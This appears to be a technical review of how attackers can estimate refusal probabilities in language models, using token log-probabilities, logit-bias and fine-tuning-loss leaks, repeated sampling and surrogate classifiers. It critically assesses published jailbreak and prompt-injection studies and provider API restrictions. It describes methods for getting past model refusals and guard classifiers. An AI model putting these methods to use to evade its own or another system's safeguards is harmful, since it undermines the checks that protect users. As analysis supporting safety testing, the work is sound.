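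upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is good once n is above about 30. After 10 refusals, the exact bound is 26%, so the model might still accept the input one time in four. After 100 refusals the bound is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the acceptance probability is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 refusals in a row. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small study found no harm, and the same warning applies to concluding that a model will always refuse an input because it refused ten times.

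An attacker searching for a better prompt can't rank candidates whose sampled responses are all refusals. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a probability is far below 1/n, the average of n samples is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. The paper samples inputs to a model that always picks its most likely token, whereas the attacker samples responses to one input, but the arithmetic is the same.

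All of this assumes that each repeat is an independent draw. A deterministic target gives the same answer every time it receives the same query, so a hundred refusals count as one observation and the 3/n bound doesn't apply. Guard classifiers that score a text and block it above a fixed threshold normally behave this way. The attacker can then learn more only by changing the input, as label-only attacks do. Log-probabilities would still rank inputs to a deterministic language model, because the model computes a probability for every token before the software picks the most likely one.

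### Counting the bits

The examples so far use invented probabilities. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to measure the value of feedback in real attacks. They estimate the mutual information I between what the attacker observes and whether the attack succeeds, in bits per query. They then predict the number of queries N from I and from ε, the chance of failure that the attacker will tolerate:

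N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I

With ε at 1%, the numerator is about 6.6, so an attacker who gets 0.01 bits per query would need about 660 queries, and one who gets 0.1 bits would need about 66.

In tests on seven models, attackers who saw only the answer text needed about 1,000 queries. Adding token scores cut this to about 100, and showing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. The tests covered jailbreaks, attacks that extract hidden instructions, and attacks that recover material a model had been trained to forget.

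For attacks that adapt to earlier responses, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the information gained per query. The theory predicts a slope of −1 on a log-log plot, and the measured slopes for the seven models ran from −0.97 to −1.03. Attacks that paraphrased the request until something worked, ignoring the feedback, had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26.

The tenfold reduction in queries with token scores is a rough figure. In their conclusion, Kaneko and Baldwin instead describe a drop from thousands of queries to tens when the model reveals either token scores or its reasoning. But they stopped every attack at 2,000 queries, so they couldn't have directly measured attacks that needed several thousand.

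The theory also has a flaw, so the measured trend is better evidence than the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a strict minimum, but it can overstate the number of queries needed. A query that revealed a yes-or-no fact with certainty would leak one bit and leave nothing more to learn, yet for a 1% error rate the formula would still give a minimum of about seven queries.

### Refusals start alike

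Fu and colleagues looked for a signal that an attacker could use when every response is a refusal. They recorded the first-token probabilities of three open-weight models on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and treated these as the patterns for refusals and compliant answers. Then they calculated how similar the distributions within each set were:

S = 1 / (1 + JSD)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far the distributions in a set lie from their average. Fu and colleagues scale it from 0 to 1, where 0 means all the distributions are identical.

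| Similarity among | Llama-3-8B | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.975 | 0.914 | 0.741 |
| Compliant answers | 0.566 | 0.538 | 0.521 |

The compliant answers are nearly as varied as the measure allows, since S cannot fall below 0.5. Llama's refusals are almost uniform, and Qwen's are noticeably less so. The low S for Qwen's compliant answers suggests that its reasoning mode was off, since otherwise nearly every response would have started with the same token.

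The comparison has a weakness, because the two sets contain different requests. Answers to harmless questions may start in many ways simply because the questions are varied, which is little evidence of how a model starts when it complies with a harmful request. In a test closer to an attacker's situation, Fu and colleagues next added jailbreak templates, which are reusable passages of text placed around a request. Compliant openings then became about as uniform as refusals. The number of different tokens in the top-20 lists fell from several hundred to under 100, which makes truncated lists easier to compare.

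Their attack scores an input by how far its first-token distribution lies from the average refusal, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the attacker doesn't need to know how a compliant answer would begin. The drawback is that the score doesn't show whether a change makes compliance more or less likely. In the previous section's worked example, moving ten percentage points from "I" to "Sure" gives a divergence of 0.12 from the original distribution. Moving twenty points from "I" to "Sorry" gives nearly the same divergence, 0.11, although acceptance falls from 12.4% to 10.4%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't guarantee success, since the model may write something irrelevant, and they also test the most promising templates in real attacks.

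To obtain the distribution, Fu and colleagues read all the probabilities from the open models. For OpenAI's models, they used the top 20 and treated every other token as negligible. Where a model returned no probabilities, they sampled its first token ten times per input. By Carter and Woolson's formula, a token that never appears in ten draws could still have a probability of up to 26%, so this method can detect only large shifts. Fu and colleagues also admit that repeated sampling substantially raises the cost of the attack, and that this mostly limits it to models with log-probabilities or to attackers who don't mind the expense.

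### How much the probabilities contributed

The full attack had high success rates, including 95% on GPT-4.1 for a benchmark of 100 harmful requests. To see which parts mattered, Fu and colleagues tested the attack with pieces removed (an ablation). One version used the divergence score to search for extra text to add to the plain request. Another used a selected template without the search.

| Version of the attack | Llama-3-8B | Phi-3.5-mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3 Haiku |
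|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search alone | 8% | 15% | 8% | 0% |
| Selected template alone | 60% | 91% | 81% | 74% |
| Both | 92% | 100% | 95% | 91% |

Fu and colleagues used the divergence score to choose the templates as well as to guide the search, so the middle row already benefits from the probabilities. They didn't test templates chosen at random or by success rate alone, or a search that added text without following the score, so the results don't show how much of the 95% depends on the probabilities. The top row does show that the signal was a poor guide when the search started from a plain request, perhaps because the refusal was so dominant there that small changes in the input barely affected it.

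The results also can't be used to measure the advantage of log-probabilities over sampling, because the models differ in much more than their interfaces. The full attack reached 95% on GPT-4.1, which returned its top 20 log-probabilities, and 91% on Claude 3 Haiku, which returned none. Models with the same access differed by more than these four points. The attack reached 82% on GPT-4.1-nano, which had the same interface as GPT-4.1, and only 59% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the attacker no more information than Haiku did. A fair test would attack one model twice, once with its log-probabilities and once with samples only.

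A separate filter reduced the advantage. When Fu and colleagues screened GPT-4.1-nano's outputs with the guard classifier Llama Guard, their attack's success rate fell from 82% to 51%, while that of TAP, an attack that uses only the text of responses, went from 50% to 49%. On Llama-3-8B with the same filter, TAP did better than their attack, at 45% against 36%. This fits the earlier point that the language model's token probabilities contain no direct information about the guard's decision.

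### What a shorter list costs

Fu and colleagues also ran the log-probability attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which searches for inputs that make one affirmative token, such as "Sure", more likely. It succeeded on 88% to 99% of requests on the three open models, where log-probabilities were available for the full vocabulary, but on only 12% on GPT-4.1 and 32% on GPT-4.1-nano. Fu and colleagues attribute the lower rates mainly to the truncated list, because "Sure" was often not among the top 20 tokens, which left the search without a score to improve. The same attack reached 94% on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a commercial interface doesn't always stop it.

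*JULI* provides a cleaner comparison because it used the same method on the same model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and changed how many log-probabilities the attacker could see. Unlike a jailbreak search, the method leaves the request unchanged. It uses a small trained network to choose different tokens for the response, one at a time, from the probabilities that the target returns. GPT-4 scored each response from 0 to 5 for how much useful harmful information it contained, so these figures are not success rates. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are two sets of harmful requests.

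| Log-probabilities visible | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| All (about 128,000) | 3.05 | 2.83 |
| Top 50 | 2.67 | 2.79 |
| Top 10 | 2.09 | 1.23 |
| Top 5 | 2.21 | 1.67 |
| No attack | 0.39 | 0.29 |

On both sets, the attack scored higher with five log-probabilities than with ten, but this is probably noise. In a separate check on AdvBench, five runs with different random seeds scored between 2.30 and 2.82, a range more than four times as wide as the AdvBench gap between top-5 and top-10. The gap on MaliciousInstruct is larger, at 0.44, but is still smaller than that range.

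When the attack had only the top five log-probabilities instead of the full vocabulary, its score fell by more than a quarter on AdvBench and by about 40% on MaliciousInstruct, although *JULI* describes the two AdvBench results as comparable. Most of that loss came when the number of tokens was cut from 50 to 10. Even with five log-probabilities, the score was far higher than without an attack.

Part of the reason is that models often rank the tokens of a harmful answer highly even when they don't output them. For several models, more than 85% of the tokens in a set of harmful responses were among the model's five most likely tokens at that point in the text. An attacker who can choose each token of the response can therefore find most of the tokens they need in a list of five. But if the attacker can change only the input and is watching for one particular word at the start of a refusal,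 even a list of the top 20 tokens may not include it.

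## What model interfaces reveal, hide and leak

An attacker may still be able to find the probability of a token that isn't among the 20 an interface lists. In early 2024, users of some OpenAI and Google models could calculate it from the numbers the interface returned. Later that year, researchers found that Google's service for customizing its Gemini models revealed similar information. The companies have since restricted both methods, and some newer models return no log-probabilities at all, so whether a log-probability attack is realistic depends on the model, its settings and the date.

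### Four meanings of "hidden"

Researchers often describe the probabilities of closed models as hidden. The word can cover four quite different situations.

| Situation | What the attacker can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never returned | What the text shows, or an estimate from repeated sampling | GPT-6 Astra, from its release in September 2026 |
| Truncated | Exact values for the listed tokens and an upper limit for the rest | GPT-4.1, which returned the top 20 |
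| Recoverable from other outputs | Values for unlisted tokens, by calculation | Some OpenAI and Google models in early 2024 |
| Leaked through another service | Noisy estimates | Gemini's fine-tuning service until April 2025 |

Attackers can estimate a probability that the provider never returns by sampling, but smaller probabilities take more queries. Calculating it from other outputs takes only a query or two, however small the probability is.

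One model can be in several rows, because a company may run several services on top of it. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) attacked Gemini models whose ordinary interface gave them no log-probabilities, using a substitute from the fine-tuning service. They also report that, at the time, Cohere and GooseAI returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, OpenAI returned the top 20, and some other providers returned none.

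### The logit-bias episode

Some interfaces let developers add a number, called a logit bias, to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. A large negative bias can ban a word, and a positive one can make it more common. In early 2024, several companies offered this option on models that also returned log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. OpenAI allowed biases from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens at once.

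A token's odds are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Adding a bias b to one token multiplies its odds by eᵇ:

p′ / (1 − p′) = eᵇ × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the token's original probability and p′ is its probability with the bias. If the bias is large enough to lift the token into the list, the interface returns p′. The user already knows b and can solve for p:

p = p′ / (p′ + eᵇ(1 − p′))

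For the two inputs in the previous section, the probability of "Sure" was 0.01% and 0.02%, normally too low to appear in a short list. A bias of 10 would raise these values to about 69% and 82%, and the attacker could use the formula to recover the original probabilities. An attacker could therefore learn as much about any chosen word from the short list as from the full vocabulary.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this principle to copy part of a model, with no interest in its refusals. The last step of a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers, the hidden state h, by a fixed matrix of weights W to get the logits z:

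z = W · h

The hidden state typically has at most a few thousand entries, while GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each with its own logit. Because the model computes all the logits from the hidden state using the matrix W, anyone who collects enough full sets of logits can work out the size of the hidden state. They can also reconstruct W, apart from a transformation that can't be determined from the outputs.

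Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final matrix of ada and babbage, two older OpenAI models, for less than $20, and found that their hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 entries. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the hidden-state size, for under $200, and estimated that extracting the whole matrix would cost under $2,000. They also ran the extraction on six models with public weights so they could check the results. The recovered size was off by at most one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

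These results reveal little about when a model refuses. But a jailbreak search needs much less information than stealing a model does, since it may track the probabilities of only one or two words. PAL, a jailbreak method from the same period, used the logit-bias calculation to score its candidate inputs.

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. A success rate that depended on combining a logit bias with returned log-probabilities therefore applies to the interfaces of early 2024. OpenAI still documents both options, but the calculation that combined them may no longer work.

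Removing the log-probabilities while keeping the logit bias may not stop the leak. Carlini and colleagues also studied such an interface, as a restriction that providers might adopt in future. Its users can still see whether a known shift in a token's score changes the output, which leaks the same information more slowly.

### The fine-tuning episode

Several AI companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples. The customer uploads inputs paired with desired responses, and the service trains the model on them and reports how the training is going. The main figure it reports is the loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the desired response. The standard version for language models is:

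loss = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The loss is the log-probability of the whole desired response with its sign reversed. For the earlier ten-token sentence with a probability of 0.35, the loss would be 1.05. Anyone who knows the loss can calculate the probability, even if the ordinary interface never returns it.

Training normally changes the model, so the reported loss soon stops describing the original. Labunets and colleagues found that when training barely changed a Gemini model, the loss approximated the original model's log-probabilities. The signal was noisy, and Google didn't document exactly how it computed the loss. The service also shuffled the examples before reporting their losses, so the researchers had to infer which loss belonged to which example. The signal was still good enough to guide an automated search.

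They used it for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, such as an email or a web page. The model then follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. On the PurpleLlama benchmark, the attacks succeeded in 65% to 82% of cases, depending on the Gemini model, and inputs found on one Gemini model often worked on another.

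These figures aren't evidence about refusals. In one case, the hidden instruction was to falsely report that a short program would output 10, which safety training doesn't forbid. A jailbreak search could in principle use the same leak to measure the likelihood of an agreeable opening to a harmful answer, with all the weaknesses of that measure. The provider could also scan the uploaded examples for prohibited content, although Labunets and colleagues warn that users can disguise it.

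The researchers told Google about the problem on November 18, 2024. In early April 2025, Google limited the settings that the attack relied on, explaining that this would stop users from matching reported losses to individual inputs. Labunets and colleagues argue that the conflict between security and usefulness remains, because ordinary developers need detailed training figures and control over the settings to fine-tune well.

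### OpenAI's models in late 2026

As of late November 2026, OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* still described an option to return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position. Support varies by model, and for recent models it depends mainly on whether the model reasons before answering. Developers control this with a setting called reasoning effort, and on some models they can turn reasoning off.

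OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2* states that GPT-5.2 accepts requests for log-probabilities only when reasoning is off, which was the default setting for that model. The same condition applies to GPT-5.1, while the original GPT-5 models return an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability option whenever reasoning is on, which implies that they can keep it when reasoning is off. Two of the GPT-6 models don't allow reasoning to be turned off.

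| OpenAI model | Log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's guides |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | Not available |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available, because reasoning is always on |

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms in its September 3 entry that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support log-probabilities. The table leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which launched on November 17 (Search Engine Journal, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*). The API reference includes a sample response from GPT-6.2 Astra with an empty log-probability field, but the sample request didn't ask for log-probabilities, so the empty field doesn't show whether the model supports them.

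The documented option hasn't always worked. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from around March 2026, users tested several models with reasoning off. They could usually get the log-probability of the token the model produced, but asking for two or more alternatives caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 returned five. One user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from GPT-5.4 mini. These look more like faults than a policy, because the errors were generic, whereas OpenAI's deliberate block returns the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

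An attacker learns much less from the log-probability of the produced token alone than from a list of log-probabilities for several candidate tokens. In the worked example from the second section, a response that starts with "I" would reveal that token's 70% probability but not the probability of "Sure", which starts only one response in 50.

OpenAI gives no reason for the restriction in these guides or in the changelog. Along with log-probabilities, it withdraws two sampling settings, temperature and top-p, which don't return any information. The restriction could be part of a general policy on how reasoning models generate text, so it isn't good evidence of a security motive.

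Testers can't set GPT-6 Astra's temperature to zero, so they can't compare greedy decoding with repeated sampling on that model. OpenAI's newer models also reject requests that specify how many responses to generate, so testers have to send a separate request for each sample. Older models could return several samples per request.

Some models return log-probabilities only with reasoning off. Without a chain of thought, the first token is the start of the answer, so its probability is easier to interpret. But many customers use these models with reasoning on, which is the default for GPT-6.1 Terra, and the models may then refuse different requests. An attacker can search with reasoning off and try the results with reasoning on, but a report of that test should give the success rates for both settings.

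### Google, Anthropic and open-weight models

The evidence on Google's recent models comes from developers' posts. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had started rejecting requests for log-probabilities on Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI. The option had worked until that day in 2026. A second user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that log-probabilities were missing both on Vertex and in AI Studio, Google's simpler service for developers. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply, which gave no reason, was that it was "WAI" (working as intended) and that Google's 3-series models no longer return log-probabilities.

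J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a previous-generation model, but a user in the other thread wrote that the option had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 as well. The disagreement may soon stop mattering. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), which collected the companies' announced dates in mid-November, lists December 1, 2026 as the date from which Google would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to 3-series models. If the forum reply is right about that whole series, developers who relied on the older models would lose their log-probabilities without changing their code.

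OpenAI is also retiring models that return log-probabilities. According to TecAdmin's list, the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions leave the API on January 14, 2027, and GPT-5.1 follows on April 1. Fu and colleagues used the top 20 log-probabilities to reach a 95% success rate on GPT-4.1. Their result will remain valid, but outsiders won't be able to reproduce it through OpenAI's API once GPT-4.1 is removed.

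Fu and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned no log-probabilities. Both models are several generations old, so the result doesn't establish what Anthropic's current interface returns.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't restrict or later withdraw access to the model's probabilities. A company that hosts the model can return only a few log-probabilities, or none, but an attacker who knows which model it is can download the weights and compute the probabilities. These will match the hosted model's only if the company hasn't fine-tuned it or added hidden instructions.

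### Other signals

An interface can return useful signals besides token probabilities. On June 4, 2026, OpenAI added an option to receive moderation scores for both the user's input and the generated output along with a model's response. A separate moderation model produces these scores by rating content for harm. They don't estimate whether the language model will comply, and OpenAI doesn't say in the changelog that it uses them to block requests.

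They could still matter for products that other companies build. Suppose a company uses this moderation model as its guard classifier and blocks any request that scores above some threshold. Users of the product see only whether their request was blocked. But anyone with an OpenAI account can get the model's scores for the same text, so only the company's threshold would be secret.

Reasoning text is another possible signal. In Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, it reduced the number of queries attackers needed by more than token scores did. OpenAI offers concise summaries of GPT-5.2's reasoning. A summary probably reveals less than the full text, but unlike a stock refusal, it might still show signs of hesitation before the model refused.

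The format of the response can also help attackers. OpenAI's API reference lists a separate field for refusals in each message. When the interface fills in that field, an attacker can recognize the refusal without a judge. This makes labels easier to collect but doesn't show how close the model came to complying.

### What legitimate users lose

Developers use log-probabilities mostly to measure a model's confidence in its output. OpenAI's tutorial on the feature uses a model to sort news headlines into four categories. Suppose that for one headline the model gives "Technology" a probability of 0.55 and "Business" 0.40. The text output is "Technology", as it would be at 0.99. With the probabilities, the developer can send doubtful headlines to a person and accept the clear ones automatically.

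Without log-probabilities, the developer can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Estimating the 0.55 probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 380 responses, compared with a single request when log-probabilities are available. This may be affordable for a few important decisions, but not for a program that sorts thousands of headlines a day.

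One developer described this loss in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum. The developer's company used log-probabilities to score confidence in each answer from a system that looks up documents and writes answers from them. The company had to drop this check when it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and the developer asked for other ways to score confidence. The user who reported the error with the Gemini previews was running the model as a classifier.

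Log-probabilities have a similar use in speech transcription. Microsoft describes them, for some OpenAI transcription models, as a way to understand the model's confidence in the transcript, so that a person can check the doubtful words. OpenAI plans to shut down its own versions of those models on February 26, 2027.

Losing access to log-probabilities matters less where they measure confidence poorly. A long answer can have a low probability just because the model could have worded it in many ways, and a model can give a high probability to a false statement. Log-probabilities are most useful when the answer is a single token from a short list, as with the headlines, and would have been a rougher guide for the document system.

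Hiding log-probabilities also makes safety testing harder for outsiders. A tester who can read them may notice in one query that a compliant opening has become 100 times as likely after a model update, even if it is still far too rare to show up in samples. Without them, the tester has to repeat the query tens of thousands of times. The company that trained the model can still read every probability, so the extra work falls on independent testers and on customers who want to check the company's claims.

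## Surrogate classifiers and how faithfully they predict refusals

When an interface returns no log-probabilities, an attacker can try to predict whether the target model will accept or refuse an input. Attackers usually do this with a surrogate classifier, a model that they can inspect. An attacker who relies on sampling has to sample again for every new input, but a surrogate can generalize from the target's response to one request to similar requests. Its usefulness depends on its fidelity, which is how often its predictions match the target's decisions. Fidelity can be much lower on the inputs that a search produces than on the inputs that researchers use to measure it.

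### What the attacker needs for each kind

| Kind of surrogate | What the attacker needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Label-trained | Inputs that the target has accepted or refused | Whether the target will accept a new input |
| Success-rate predictor | Repeated results or scores for many inputs | How often an input will succeed, or which of two will succeed more often |
| Weight-based | The target's weights | Whether the target will accept, judging by its internal state |

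Only label-trained surrogates and success-rate predictors can replace hidden probabilities in a black-box test. Someone with the target's weights can already compute every log-probability, so a weight-based surrogate adds no information about the target, though it can reduce the compute a search needs or give the search a better objective. Unlike a proxy model, none of these surrogates generates responses.

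A surrogate trained on accept-or-refuse labels can learn a guard classifier's decisions as well as the language model's, because the labels come from the whole system. This is an advantage over log-probabilities, which come from the language model alone.

### Surrogates trained on observed refusals

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, built an early surrogate for ChatGPT. They labelled a small set of responses by hand and trained a classifier to recognize refusals with 96% accuracy. They used it to label many more responses, then trained a second classifier to predict from the question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse. Its predictions were correct for 76% of 985 hand-labelled questions. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often ChatGPT refused. If ChatGPT had refused 70% of the questions, a classifier that always predicted a refusal would have scored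 70%.

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) made a more ambitious attempt in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the safety behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, using only those systems' outputs. Their main result is a "rule matching rate" above 92% for less than $85 in API fees. But this rate comes from a multiple-choice questionnaire about ethical values, so it doesn't measure how well the surrogates predict refusals.

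A second test came closer to measuring how well the surrogates predict refusals, but it still compared their predictions with the queries' labels, not with the targets' decisions. The surrogates distinguished malicious queries from benign ones with 84–90% accuracy on the kind of data they were trained on and 80–87% on a different dataset. On the familiar kind of data, they also missed 15–27% of the malicious queries. An attacker would treat those queries as promising inputs, but the target may well refuse them.

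The surrogate also did not always imitate ChatGPT closely. On a set of jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard gave the surrogate's responses a toxicity score of 0.201, eight times the 0.025 it gave ChatGPT's.

### Predicting which version succeeds more often

A jailbreak search has to pick the best of many similar inputs, so predicting "refused" for all of them is little use. Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024), in *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, addressed this with a small neural network. A separate classifier scored the target's responses to earlier attempts for harm, and the network was trained on those scores to predict the scores of untried inputs. The attacker sends only the most promising inputs to the target. Jawad and colleagues report that this method, which doesn't use log-probabilities, achieved success rates above 80% on several models.

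Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, studied refusal prediction itself. They took 80 harmful questions from two public benchmarks and used one general technique to write 75 versions of each. They sent every version 20 times to each of three targets (Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o mini and a Qwen model), for a total of 120,000 queries per target.

Predicting the success rates directly was only about 60% accurate. The researchers attribute this to differences between topics. A target might answer more than half of the prompts about password cracking but under 10% of those about suicide, so the same rate can be high for one topic and low for another. They therefore fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on an easier task called ranking regression, in which the surrogate takes two versions of the same question and predicts which one succeeds more often.

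They trained the surrogate on 60 of the questions and tested it on the other 20. They dropped every pair whose measured success rates differed by less than 20 percentage points. The table gives the share of remaining pairs that the surrogate ranked correctly; guessing would score 50%.

| Target | Which version gets more harmful answers | Which version gets more long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.0% | 90.7% |
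| GPT-4o mini | 69.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | 73.5% | 79.2% |

The right-hand column identifies refusals by length, counting any response over 300 characters as long. Length is easier to predict, but a long, careful refusal would count the same as a full answer. For the middle column, GPT-5 nano judged each long response three times, and the response counted as harmful if at least one verdict was "unsafe".

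To rank many versions at once, Zhang, Xi and colleagues propose giving each version i a score sᵢ that best fits the pairwise predictions:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

A version that leads another by one point has a 73% chance of being the better one. When the researchers kept only the 20 highest-ranked of 100 versions for each question, the average success rate rose in every test. The smallest gain was from 42.5% to 49.7% on GPT-4o mini, and the largest from 40.3% to 57.8% on Qwen. The expected number of queries before the first success fell by 62–88%. However, the calculation allows 20 tries for every version that fails before moving to the next, which makes the unguided search look slow.

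These results show that success rates are partly predictable from the wording alone, but the test conditions were favourable. The versions already succeeded 41–69% of the time on average, depending on the target and benchmark, whereas a search against a well-defended system may start with almost no successes. Dropping near-ties removed comparisons that a search often has to make, since most small edits change the success rate only slightly. The surrogate ranked new versions of its training questions correctly 83–84% of the time, so some of what it learned applied only to those questions.

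Noise in the labels probably lowered the accuracy. If two versions each succeed exactly half the time, their measured success rates over 20 samples each will differ by at least 20 percentage points in about 27% of comparisons. No surrogate could predict which version in such a pair will score higher. Zhang, Xi and colleagues also note that they tested only one type of attack, and that a surrogate this small may not be able to model a much larger target.

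### A classifier inside the target

The most detailed study of fidelity, *Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026), uses the target's own weights. It starts from the hypothesis that safety training creates a classifier inside the language model, so that part of the network sorts requests into those to refuse and those to answer, while the rest does other work, such as composing the response. If so, an attacker could cut out the classifier and attack it alone.

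A language model passes each input through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a new internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The researchers first checked whether harmful and harmless prompts produce different states. For each prompt they calculated a silhouette score:

s = (d_other − d_own) / max(d_other, d_own)

Here d_own is the average distance to prompts in the same group and d_other is the average distance to prompts in the other group. If d_own is 3 and d_other is 4, the score is 0.25, which the researchers count as weak separation. A score of 0.5 is reasonable separation, and a score below zero means the groups overlap.

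They ran the test on Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 7B and IBM's Granite 3.1 8B. They used AdvBench, with 520 harmful requests and 520 harmless rewrites, and a sample of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark designed to catch models that refuse harmless requests. In every case the separation peaked partway through the model and then declined. The researchers suggest that later layers add information for other tasks, which would be consistent with a classifier not needing the whole network.

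The test shows that the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that it uses the distinction to decide whether to refuse. The successful jailbreaks that Kumar and Ahuja discuss show that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

### Fidelity on ordinary prompts

To build a surrogate, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues keep only the first part of the target's layers. They then train a linear classifier to predict, from the internal state at the end of the prompt, whether the full model will refuse. The labels come from the full model's responses, including its mistakes, because the aim is to copy its decisions.

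They measure agreement with the F1 score:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

TP is the number of the target's refusals that the surrogate correctly predicts, FP is the number of prompts it wrongly predicts the target will refuse, and FN is the number of refusals it misses. On both datasets, the best surrogates scored above 80% using only the first 20% of the model's layers.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the target's refusals mostly follow the prompts' labels. The researchers also report F1 scores for how well each target's refusals matched those labels. F1 doesn't change when the prediction and the truth are swapped, so a perfect detector of harmful prompts would get the same scores when predicting each target's refusals.

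| Target | AdvBench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.89 |

A classifier that perfectly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, without any information about the target, would therefore score at least 0.83. A surrogate has to beat these figures to show that it has learned anything specific to its target. Llama 2 on OR-Bench is the hardest case, because the model refused 208 of the 500 harmless prompts.

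*Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (2026) reports almost perfect predictions of refusal from layer 10 onward in Llama 2 7B, and strong ones from layer 5 in a hardened version of Mistral 7B. However, the test uses only harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, so a detector of harmful topics would do just as well.

Surrogates also needed more of the model when the test prompts came from a different dataset than the training prompts. Gemma's surrogate reached an F1 of 0.9 with about 20% of the model when both sets of prompts came from AdvBench. When the researchers tested it on OR-Bench, it needed about 50%. They think the smaller surrogates had learned patterns in how each dataset was written. For example, AdvBench consists of instructions, while OR-Bench also includes questions.

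### Fidelity on adversarial inputs

The researchers next tested the surrogates on inputs from an automated white-box attack on the full model. They took the harmful requests that the attack had got the model to accept and checked how many the surrogate also classed as accepted. Agreement stabilised only when the surrogate contained at least half of the model. It then levelled off above 70% for most combinations of model and dataset, and exceeded 95% on Llama 2. The researchers conclude that surrogates with less than half of the model don't represent its safety decisions, even though much smaller ones had looked accurate on ordinary prompts.

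But the test includes only inputs that the target accepted, so a surrogate that predicted acceptance for everything would score 100%. The attack succeeded against Llama 2 on 113 of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests and failed on 407. If the surrogate correctly classed 95% of the 113 as accepted but also wrongly classed half of the 407 as accepted, only about a third of its predicted acceptances would be right. A faithful surrogate must therefore also agree with the target on failed attacks.

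### Attacking the target through its surrogate

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' most useful result for an attacker came from running the attack on the surrogate and then sending the resulting inputs to the full model. When the surrogate used half of Llama 2's layers, 70% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 22% when they attacked the whole model directly. The search took about 350 seconds per request instead of 850, and needed 14 GB of graphics memory instead of 31 GB.

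The researchers attribute the higher success rate mainly to the objective. The direct attack is designed to make one fixed, agreeable opening more likely, while the surrogate attack is designed to change the prediction from "refuse" to "comply", whatever words the answer uses. Geisler and colleagues' better results without a fixed opening support this explanation. But the comparison on Llama 2 changed both the objective and the number of layers, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

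For three of the four models, attack success peaked at above 70% with roughly 60% of the model's layers, rather than rising steadily as more layers were used. The advantage over a direct attack was clearest on Llama 2, where the direct attack did badly. On AdvBench, direct attacks already succeeded on 91% of requests to Granite and 94% to Qwen2.5, which left little room for a surrogate to do better.

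Three features of the study limit how far its results apply to black-box tests. First, the attacker builds the surrogate from the target's weights, so the 70% figure is not evidence that someone with only API access could achieve the same.

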